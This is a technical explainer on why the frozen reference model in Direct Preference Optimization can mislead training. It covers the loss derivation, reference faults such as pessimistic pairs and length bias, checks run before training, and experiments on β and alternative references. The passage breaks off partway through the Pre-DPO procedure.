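# Hedging against an unreliable reference model in preference fine-tuning

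## What the reference model does in DPO, and the ways it can be wrong

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using such judgements. DPO is still in use. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of openly released models, runs it after supervised fine-tuning and before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

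DPO trains a policy, π_θ, using a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy of the policy from before the first update. The training loss compares the two models' probabilities on every pair of responses, so poor reference probabilities introduce errors into the policy's training. Hedging against an unreliable reference means changing the loss, the data or the reference itself so that these errors do less damage. Which hedge makes sense depends on how the loss uses the reference.

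### From preference pairs to a loss

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further on examples of good responses, raising the probability of each example. The resulting model is usually both the starting point for DPO and the reference.

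Unlike SFT data, preference data includes examples of what to avoid. Each preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. A human rater or another model acting as judge decides which response is preferred.

To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y) and that a rater picks y_1 over y_2 with probability

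σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance of being preferred. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

Two-stage RLHF uses this model directly. In the first stage the trainer fits a separate reward model to the pairs by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). In the second, the trainer adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called PPO, to maximise

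average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and the coefficient β sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses in its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. (One can also read the penalty as a hedge against a wrong reward.)

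DPO reaches the same optimum without the reward model. The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues goes as follows. Take a single prompt and divide the objective by −β. Maximising it is then the same as minimising the policy's average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here the partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt. The optimum is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divided by Z(x).

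Nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible text. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is identical for both responses, and it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β [log π_opt(y_w|x) − log π_opt(y_l|x)] − β [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

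The second bracket is the reference margin, Δ_ref. The first has the same form for the optimal policy. Putting the trainable policy in its place gives the policy margin, Δ_θ = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), and the negative log-likelihood of the label is the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), averaged over the pairs.

### One number per pair

The reference model enters the DPO loss only as a single number per pair. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) took advantage of this in its DPO runs by computing the reference log-probabilities for all pairs before the first update and keeping no reference model in memory afterwards. The reference is in effect an extra column in the dataset, so one can inspect it before training and treat a wrong entry like any other data error.

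The gradient makes the column's role clearer. For one pair it is

−β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · (gradient of Δ_θ).

The policy alone determines the direction of the update, which is towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The reference affects only the update's size, through the weight σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), which lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the policy margin Δ_θ grows relative to the reference margin Δ_ref.

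When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, Δ_θ equals Δ_ref on every pair, so the formula gives every pair a weight of exactly one half, however good or bad the reference is. The first update therefore contains no reference error. After that, the weight depends on how far the policy margin has moved since the start, not on how large the margin is now. With β = 0.1, a pair whose margin has gone from −30 to −10 and a pair whose margin has gone from +10 to +30 both get weight 0.12. On the first pair, the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, yet the training signal has faded. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. If the reference is a different model from the starting policy, Δ_θ and Δ_ref don't cancel at the start, and reference errors affect the updates from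 the beginning.

The reference also fixes where training would end if it ran to perfection. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove a formula for this. If a share α of raters favours the chosen response, the optimal policy margin is

Δ_ref + (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α)).

So an error in Δ_ref shifts the optimal margin by the same amount, whatever the value of β. Suppose 80% of raters favour the chosen response and β is 0.1. The preference then adds 13.9 to the margin. If the reference margin is −20, the perfectly trained policy has a margin of about −6 and still ranks the pair incorrectly. Using real data, Chen and colleagues applied their formula to four public chat models and found that ideal training would rank between 67% and 100% of pairs correctly, depending on the model, on β and on whether they corrected for length.

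### Four faults under one name

"Miscalibrated" is used loosely for at least four distinct faults in a reference model. In statistics, a forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A language model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense as a predictor of text and still be a poor guide to which of two texts a rater would choose.

**(a) The reference ranks the rejected response higher.** For example, it may give a fluent but wrong answer a higher probability than a correct answer in unusual wording. Δ_ref is then negative, and the pair is called pessimistic. Such pairs are common. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested two SFT models on the validation pairs of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset labelled by GPT-4. The models gave the chosen response the higher probability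 in only 43.5% and 43.9% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Yuan and colleagues counted about 45% pessimistic pairs on the training data even for a reference that had already had preference training.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. The derivation doesn't require the reference to rank well. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent every reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, with any reference that gives every response a positive probability. On that view, a negative Δ_ref is a prior, and the optimum correctly weighs it against the labels. The objection is that users sample from the policy and never see the margin relative to the reference. If they want the policy to favour the chosen response outright, a strongly negative Δ_ref makes that harder.

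**(b) The reference's token probabilities are noisy or overconfident.** If the reference gives one name in the chosen response a probability of 0.001 where 0.01 would be right, that token alone lowers Δ_ref by 2.3. Such errors add up over a response of several hundred tokens, and unlike a ranking error they can push the margin in either direction. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed partly for references that are "not well-calibrated at the token level". As evidence, the paper plots the reference's margin during training and points to random fluctuations. Since the reference is frozen, those fluctuations can only come from the changing batches of pairs. They are good evidence that the margin carries little information about preference, which is closer to fault (a), but they don't measure token noise. Measuring that would require a second estimate of the same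 probabilities, for instance from another SFT run.

**(c) The reference is not the model that generated the data.** In *Olmo 3*, for example, the developers used DPO to train their own reasoning models on responses written by Qwen models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a more extreme design, in which two outside models write all the responses and the larger model's response always counts as chosen. Rafailov and colleagues originally assumed that the SFT model writes both responses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) still treats a known or well-specified generating model as the typical case, an assumption that holds automatically when the model in training wrote the pairs.

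The derivation above does not depend on where a pair comes from, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood takes the two responses as given. The harm comes from poor coverage. If the policy would rarely write either response, training adjusts the relative probability of two texts that matter little and affects the policy's ordinary output only through generalisation.

**(d) The summed log-probabilities mainly reflect length.** Every token adds a negative term. If a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200 both have an average log-probability of −0.8 per token, the sums are −240 and −160, and Δ_ref is −80 even though the two texts are equally predictable per token. Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses tend to be longer. In their measurements, preference-trained chat models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by summed log-probability and 53% to 54% by the average per token,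 which suggests the size of the effect. So some of the pessimistic pairs counted under (a), which rest on summed log-probabilities, are probably pessimistic only because the chosen response is longer.

It is unclear how much the length term hurts DPO itself, because the policy's summed log-probabilities contain nearly the same term. Most of it cancels in Δ_θ − Δ_ref, and at the start of training all of it does. The length term has its full effect when a method uses Δ_ref alone, for example to treat pairs differently according to its sign.

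A remedy for one of these faults may not fix another. The trainer can handle a ranking error by changing or discarding the reference margin on the affected pairs, or by looking for a better reference. Token noise needs something like averaging over several references, or a loss that allows for a range of margins.

When the data came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference on the chosen responses, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the same advice. The alternative is to have the model generate new pairs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) did this in half of its experiments. The SFT model generated five responses per prompt, a scoring model rated them, and the best and worst became the pair. Doing this continually during training is resource-intensive because a judge must keep rating new responses. As a less demanding compromise,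 *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of new pairs before training and mixing it with existing data.

To account for response length, one can divide each response's policy–reference log-ratio by its number of tokens before taking the difference. The OLMo runs in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* use this loss with β = 5. This is far above Rafailov and colleagues' default of 0.1 because a per-token average is much smaller than a sum.

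Chen and colleagues found that a remedy for one fault did not fix another. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on the chosen responses, which is the standard treatment for (c), but ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. This did not surprise them, since the training never shows the model which response is worse.

### Why DPO is more exposed than two-stage RLHF

In two-stage RLHF, the loss used to fit the reward model contains two rewards and no π_ref, so a bad reference cannot distort what the reward model learns from the labels. The reference enters later, in a penalty that the trainer can weaken or delete while keeping the reward. *Olmo 3* deletes this penalty in its reinforcement learning stage, where rewards come from automatic checkers and judge models, and reports no resulting instability or over-optimisation. In DPO, the reference is part of the implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),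 so changing the reference changes the reward that a given policy represents.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. Assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds, it bounds how far each method's policy falls short of the best achievable expected reward. For PPO-based methods, the bound includes the error in the estimated reward but no term for error in the reference. For DPO, the bound includes no reward-model error, but it does include the distance between the reference in use and the model that actually generated the responses, which is fault (c). These are upper bounds, so they compare the methods' guarantees, not their outcomes. The PPO bound also contains β as a term, so it is small only if the KL penalty is weak. With a strong penalty, the policy stays tied to the reference under either method.

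Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimal margin supports the same point, because it holds for both RLHF and DPO. With perfect data and perfect optimisation, both methods inherit all of the reference model's errors. DPO's extra exposure arises when the data or optimisation is imperfect, as is always the case in real training.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how far DPO and two-stage RLHF can diverge. The equivalence assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, which a real network cannot do. In their example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy's single parameter moves probability between the first two. If most comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third, DPO raises the probability of the first, which lowers that of the second, the best response.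 The expected reward falls below that of the untrained model, whereas in two-stage RLHF, they argue, it can never decrease. The reference model in this example is uniform, so its margin is zero on every pair. Some of DPO's failures therefore don't come from a bad reference, and hedging against one won't fix them.

RLHF does not always have the advantage over DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) argues that a DPO policy is harder to learn than a reward model, because the policy must capture a token-level quantity that combines the reward with the reference, while the reward model fits only the reward. But the same analysis finds that RLHF is the vulnerable method when the reward model is too weak to express the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy.

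### Leaving the reference out

The most direct response to an unreliable reference is to remove it. Meng and colleagues do so in SimPO, whose loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a fixed target margin, the same for every pair. They recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Their motive was a mismatch between training and use: after DPO training, the ranking by implicit reward and the ranking by average log-probability agreed on only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains the average log-probability directly, and it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with those of a baseline.

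Wu and colleagues interpret SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference, which gives every token the same probability, and γ as that reference's margin. Taken literally, this is not quite right, because a uniform reference gives any two responses the same average log-probability per token. Its length-normalised margin is therefore zero, so it cannot produce a positive γ. It is safer to say that SimPO replaces each pair's reference margin with the same constant.

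That removes all errors in the column, along with any useful information it held and the explicit pull towards the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the policy still stayed close to its starting point, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. Liu and colleagues tried a simpler reward, the policy's probability alone with no added regulariser, and could not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. SimPO's length normalisation and target margin may partly replace the reference.

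## How to check a reference model against the preference data

A trainer can look for most of these faults before the first update. DPO needs the values of Δ_ref anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

### Computing the margins

For each pair, the check sums the reference's log-probabilities over the tokens of each response and subtracts the rejected response's total from the chosen response's. This calculation must use the same prompt template, length limit and treatment of the end-of-sequence token (with which a model ends its answer) as the training run, because any difference changes the sums. A mismatch is easy to detect if the policy starts as a copy of the reference, since the DPO loss before the first update should then be log 2, about 0.693, on every pair. Any other value indicates a bug rather than a bad reference.

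The summary should give the share of pessimistic pairs and the mean, median and spread of the margins (for instance, the 5th and 95th percentiles). The share alone doesn't show how far below zero the margins lie, and a few very long responses can pull the mean away from the median. The spread matters relative to 1/β because the DPO weight on a pair is σ(βΔ_ref) when the policy gives both responses equal probability (Δ_θ = 0). With β = 0.1, that weight is 0.48 for a reference margin of −1 and 0.12 for a margin of −20. Many slightly negative margins may therefore do less harm than a few very negative ones.

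Yuan and colleagues measured this on the full training split of UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a fine-tuned one, and one they had trained further with SimPO. The stronger references were pessimistic less often, but the SimPO version was still pessimistic on the 45% of pairs mentioned earlier. They conclude that, in practice, a better reference can help only up to a point. However, their count uses summed log-probabilities, while SimPO trains the average per token, so the SimPO model may rank some of those pairs correctly by the per-token average.

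A histogram of the margins across pairs is more informative than the curve over training steps that Wu and colleagues plotted. If each point on that curve averages a random batch of 128 pairs, the points vary about eleven times less than individual pairs do, which hides the very negative margins.

### Taking length out

Most published figures are for ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model assigns the chosen response the higher probability. For a reference model, this is one minus the pessimistic share, apart from ties. In 2024, Chen and colleagues published a large set of these figures for 14 open models, from GPT-2 to chat models with 7 billion parameters, using samples of 1,000 examples per dataset. The models are old now, but the pattern is still instructive. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among them.

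| Dataset | Summed log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, test | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, train | 35.1–35.9% | 56.3–60.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, train | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |

In the first four rows, the summed figures hardly depend on the model. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scores 46.0% on the HH-RLHF test set and Llama-2-7B scores 46.3%, a difference well within the sampling error of about 1.6 points for 1,000 pairs. But the two splits of Stanford Human Preferences differ by more than 10 points for every model. The summed figures therefore mostly reflect a property of the dataset, most likely how often the chosen response is the longer one.

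Chen and colleagues' figures for UltraFeedback are 1.2% to 1.8% for summed log-probabilities. Each prompt there has four responses, and a model is marked correct only if it puts all four in the right order, which random guessing would do 4.2% of the time. These figures are therefore not comparable with the 43.5% and 43.9% that Liu and colleagues found for pairs from the same dataset.

The next step is to repeat the summary with each log-probability divided by the response's token count. If the pessimistic share falls a lot, length caused much of it. But averaging tends to favour long responses, just as summing favours short ones, because later tokens are easier to predict. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, plotted token probability against position for 1,000 samples and found probabilities of up to 0.9 for later tokens. Chen and colleagues add that nobody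 knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so a good normalised ranking may be a poor guide to what the model will write.

Two further comparisons avoid having to choose between the measures:

- Count how often the chosen response is the shorter one. A rule that always prefers the shorter response would have exactly this accuracy, so a reference that scores no better on summed log-probabilities may contribute nothing beyond length.
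- Recompute the pessimistic share on pairs whose two responses differ in length by less than, say, 10%. Sums and averages nearly agree there, and the pairs that remain pessimistic are the ones worth reading.

It also helps to report the correlation between Δ_ref and the difference in length. Meng and colleagues use a similar statistic, the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and response length, to compare trained models.

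### Who wrote the responses, and which tokens decide the sum

The dataset's documentation often shows whether the reference model generated the data. UltraFeedback's responses, for example, come from a pool of language models, four of which answered each prompt. If the documentation doesn't identify the source, the trainer can have the reference model answer a few hundred of the prompts, then compare the average log-probability per token it assigns to its own answers with the average it assigns to the dataset's. If the dataset's answers are much less probable, the reference model probably didn't write them. The sampling temperature has to match the one the dataset's makers used, because sampling at a low temperature produces answers with higher log-probabilities.

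The distribution of Δ_ref gives a second clue. Shao and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's original responses with responses regenerated by the model, and found that the regenerated pairs had a smaller spread of reference margins and a mean nearer zero. This is expected, because two samples from one model differ in probability only by chance and by whatever the label selects for, whereas responses from different models also differ in how closely each model's style resembles the reference's. Shao and colleagues conclude that the reference can be dropped when the model wrote its own pairs. But a mean near zero is not enough to identify such data, because large positive and negative margins can cancel.

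The last part of the check is to list the tokens with the lowest reference log-probabilities in a sample of pairs and see how much of Δ_ref they account for. A single token with probability 0.00001 contributes −11.5 to a response's log-probability, about as much as 50 tokens with probability 0.8. Shao and colleagues' plot suggests that many of these low-probability tokens will come early in the response, where the model has little context. Others may be formatting marks, rare names or the remains of a faulty template.

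The end-of-sequence token is worth reporting separately. When Liu and colleagues compared DPO-trained models with their reference, it was the most downweighted of the frequent tokens. When the models were only weakly constrained to stay close to the reference, the log-probabilities of a few tokens fell by around 10, making those tokens about 22,000 times less probable. This finding concerns training rather than Δ_ref, but it shows how much can depend on one token. A simple test is to leave out the end-of-sequence token and the single least probable token of each response, then count how many margins change sign. If many do, the reference's ranking depends on details that a slightly different fine-tuning run might reverse.

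### What a pessimistic pair does to training

Yuan and colleagues illustrate premature satisfaction with an example in which β = 1, the reference margin Δ_ref is −3 and the policy margin Δ_θ is −1. The reference gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the chosen one. Training has reduced that ratio to about 2.7 in the policy, but the rejected response is still more probable. Because the difference between the margins is −1 − (−3) = 2, the DPO weight is σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. With a neutral reference (Δ_ref = 0), the same policy would get a weight of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, about six times as much. Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, restores the larger weight by treating negative reference margins as zero.

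The size of the effect depends on β. At β = 0.1, the same two margins give nearly equal weights of 0.45 and 0.52. The weights differ sixfold again only when both margins are ten times larger, as in the earlier example of a pair that moved from −30 to −10. Sums over hundreds of tokens can easily reach such values, so the percentiles of Δ_ref show whether a dataset's problem is serious or negligible.

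Chen and colleagues express the same difficulty in terms of the loss. They prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−βΔ_ref). This holds because the loss falls as Δ_θ − Δ_ref grows, and that difference equals −Δ_ref when the policy margin Δ_θ is zero. In the example above, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127, but the policy won't rank the pair correctly until the loss reaches 0.049. A falling training loss is therefore poor evidence that the policy has corrected the reference's mistakes.

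Their 2024 experiments found that DPO mostly did not correct the reference model's ranking errors. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on the HH-RLHF data, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when the validation loss was at its lowest. The loss fell chiefly because the policy increased its margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. The pairs with the most negative reference margins were much longer than the easy pairs, which tended to have a chosen response that was plainly better.

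This result covers one dataset and small models, and it is not a fixed property of DPO. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β lets the policy reverse more rankings. Yuan and colleagues later trained Llama-3-8B using DPO with β = 0.01, and the resulting policy still ranked only 55.9% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly.

### When the label is wrong and the reference is right

A negative Δ_ref may be evidence against the label rather than the reference. *RE-PO* (2025) presents a method that estimates how likely each label is to be correct and gives doubtful labels less weight. In one of its examples, a prompt from an UltraFeedback-based dataset asks for only a whole number from 1 to 14 that names a category. Both responses begin with the correct answer, 13. The rejected response then adds a short explanation, while the chosen response invents a long series of further problems and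 solutions, many of them wrong. The method gives this label a confidence of only 0.037.

A reference would very probably have a negative summed margin on this pair because the chosen response is so much longer, and its preference for the rejected response would be correct. Premature satisfaction would be useful here because it limits how hard DPO pushes the policy towards the bad answer. Yuan and colleagues concede that their method may amplify the noise where labels are very noisy and the reference correctly disagrees with them.

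A negative Δ_ref barely changes the odds that a label is wrong in the following estimate, which is simple arithmetic and not a result from the papers. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, that 45% of pairs are pessimistic, and that the reference ranks mislabelled pairs as well as it ranks the others. It must then favour the truly better response in about 56% of pairs. Of the pessimistic pairs, 12.5% have a wrong label, compared with 8% of the rest. If 56.5% of pairs are pessimistic, as Liu and colleagues measured, the pattern reverses, and 7% of the pessimistic pairs have a wrong label, compared with 13% of the rest.

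Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires evidence from outside the reference. The cheaper kind is a second reward model, trained on different labels so that it doesn't repeat the same mistakes. Suppose it ranks the better response higher 85% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the reference's. Among the pessimistic pairs where it also ranks the rejected response higher, about 45% have a wrong label under the same assumptions. This is a useful way to find possible label errors, but automatically reversing all of these labels would still introduce more errors than it fixed.

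Relabeling a sample gives better evidence. This involves drawing some pairs at random from the pessimistic group and some from the rest, shuffling the order of the two responses, hiding the original label, and asking careful raters to choose. If they overturn labels much more often in the pessimistic group, the reference is detecting label errors. If they overturn labels equally often in both groups, the reference's disagreement is not evidence of label errors and comes from the reference itself or from response length. The sample has to be fairly large, since 200 pairs from each group are too few to reliably distinguish an error rate of 12.5% from one of 8%. If the budget is small, the best pairs to relabel are those with responses of similar length and very negative margins.

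Raters should also be able to declare a tie, since on many pairs neither answer is clearly better, and a negative margin then doesn't mean that the reference model or the label is wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) presents a method for correcting preference labels that treats ties as a separate state, and tests that state on pairs that humans had annotated for ambiguity.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, points out that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct. It therefore judges each cleaning method indirectly, by training models on the cleaned data, and calls for a dataset with partly verified labels. A few hundred relabelled pairs also provide a small version of such a dataset for the preference data being checked.

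One can also test the checks by planting errors in the labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a training method on labels reversed at random and on labels reversed according to length, so that shorter responses tend to win. The pessimistic share is a poor check for the second kind of error. Summed log-probabilities favour short responses, so labels with a false preference for brevity agree with the reference more often, and these bad labels can lower the share.

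### Better rankings do not guarantee better answers

The evidence suggests that ranking accuracy alone is not enough for choosing a reference model or training method. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia-2.8B model through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 500 training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the policy had moved far enough from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

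Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' comparison on a Mistral-7B model, the reference-free objective had a higher ranking accuracy than DPO (69.7% against 60.5%) but a lower length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score (12.84 against 16.25). DPO's answers were about half as long. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found that the best-performing models did not combine the highest likelihood for better responses with the lowest for worse ones.

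Yuan and colleagues track the average policy margin on the pessimistic pairs during training, which shows whether a hedge is affecting the pairs it was meant to affect. Ranking a fixed pair only tests how a model compares two given texts. Users see text the model writes itself, so checking whether its answers have improved requires a separate measurement on newly generated responses.

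## What experiments show about choosing, updating and mixing reference models

A trainer with a poor reference can lower β so that the reference matters less, pick a different model, update the reference during training, or blend the reference's margin with a constant. Most experiments judge the result by the length-controlled win rate (LC) on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 prompts with GPT-4's own. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports uncertainties of 0.5 to 0.9 points for such scores. These account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, so a difference of less than about two points is weak evidence.

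### How strongly to hold on to the reference

Liu and colleagues varied β while keeping the usual reference, the SFT model from which training starts. They used two SFT models, one built on Mistral-7B and the other, Tulu-2-7B, built on Llama-2-7B. They trained each for three epochs on the 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In the table, accuracy is the policy's ranking accuracy on the validation pairs.

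| β | Mistral, LC | Mistral, accuracy | Tulu, LC | Tulu, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Both models do better with a β well below the common setting of 0.1, but their scores drop abruptly when β gets too small. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the Mistral model's score by almost four points. Tulu already scores lower at 0.01 than it did before preference fine-tuning.

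The policy's ranking accuracy keeps rising even where the answers deteriorate, but the implicit reward's accuracy stays between 72% and 78% at every β. DPO therefore learns the labels about equally well throughout, and β determines how far they can override the reference. This agrees with the earlier formula for the optimal margin, in which lowering β from 0.1 to 0.005 multiplies the preference term by 20 and leaves Δ_ref unchanged.

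So lowering β does hedge against a pessimistic reference, but only within a small range. Liu and colleagues partly attribute the sensitivity to extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. They also swept β on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and describe a similar trend. But its score rose only from 4.82 to 5.89 at the best β, which was again 0.02, and fluctuated in between, so this sweep adds little evidence.

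### Whether DPO needs a reference at all

The same study compared DPO with two variants on the Mistral model, each at its best β. One variant drops the reference and uses β log π_θ(y|x) as the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that this replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The best β was 100, perhaps because preventing collapse requires a bonus that large. At that setting, the variant's LC score was 12.84, as given earlier, compared with 16.25 for DPO.

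The other related method keeps a reference but doesn't condition it on the prompt. Its reward is β log π_θ(x|y), where π_θ(x|y) is the probability of the prompt given the response. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to DPO with a reference that assigns each response its probability without the prompt. It scored 13.63. Answers averaged 389 tokens with this reference, 359 with the ordinary one and 745 with none, so even a reference that ignores the prompt kept answers from becoming much longer.

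DPO's lead depended on tuning β. DPO scored 16.25 at β = 0.01, but Zephyr, a DPO-trained model whose developers used β = 0.1, scored 13.42. ORPO, a published reference-free method that adds an SFT term, fell between them with 14.7 in a comparable setting. The comparison leaves out length normalisation, which SimPO relies on, so it doesn't show that every reference-free loss is worse.

### Borrowing a stronger reference

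DPO needs only one number per pair from the reference, so any model that can score the two responses can serve as the reference, even one with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Liu and colleagues tried two chat models as references, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The policies were the same two SFT models as before.

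| Policy and reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral policy, Mistral reference | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| Mistral policy, Llama reference | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| Tulu policy, Mistral reference | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
| Tulu policy, Llama reference | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

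With the Mistral reference, the Mistral policy scored four points above its best result with the usual reference and matched the reference model's own score. The much stronger Llama reference did not improve it. Tulu showed the opposite pattern. With the Mistral reference, it stayed below its untrained score of 8.50, while with the Llama reference it reached 11.17, slightly above the 10.46 it reached with its own starting point as the reference.

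The paper suggests, as "one possible explanation", that a reference must be similar enough to the policy, which it calls compatibility. The Mistral policy and reference share a base model, while Tulu-2-7B descends from Llama-2.

This remains a conjecture, because four combinations can't separate the effect of a reference's similarity to the policy from the effects of other differences between the two references, such as size, style and training data. The authors didn't measure similarity. They mention KL divergence as a possible measure but warn that estimates of it have high variance. Tulu's gain, which is half of the positive evidence, is only 0.7 points. The Mistral policy's scores with the Llama reference also range from 9.59 to 15.37 with no clear pattern, which suggests that individual runs vary a good deal.

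The best β also rose, from 0.01 or 0.02 with the usual reference to 1.0 with either suitable stronger one. The paper reports this as an observation, but the gradient weight suggests a reason. With a borrowed reference, a pair's initial weight is σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ)) instead of one half. If the two margins differ by 20, the weight at β = 0.01 is 0.55 or 0.45, depending on which margin is larger, so the choice of reference hardly matters at first. At β = 1 the weight is almost exactly 1 or 0, so training raises the policy's margin wherever the reference's is higher, and the other pairs have almost no effect.

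On this reading, which is not in the paper, a large β turns DPO into one-sided distillation, in which the policy copies the reference's stronger preferences. That would explain why the Mistral policy finished so close to its reference and why it still scored 18.74 at β = 10, but not why Tulu degenerated with the Mistral reference at small β, where the reference should matter least at first.

A worse reference can also hurt performance. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that DPO scores fell as the reference, which was also the starting policy, was trained on more rejected responses.

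### Training a reference for the job

A trainer without a suitable outside model can make one. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, argue that the usual reference fails because it is identical to the starting policy. Early in training it gives all pairs nearly equal weight, however much the policy could learn from them, and later it holds the policy back. They want a reference that shows where the data can take the policy, and they get it by training twice:

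1. Train the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO.
2. Freeze the result and call it the guiding reference.
3. Go back to the SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the guiding reference.

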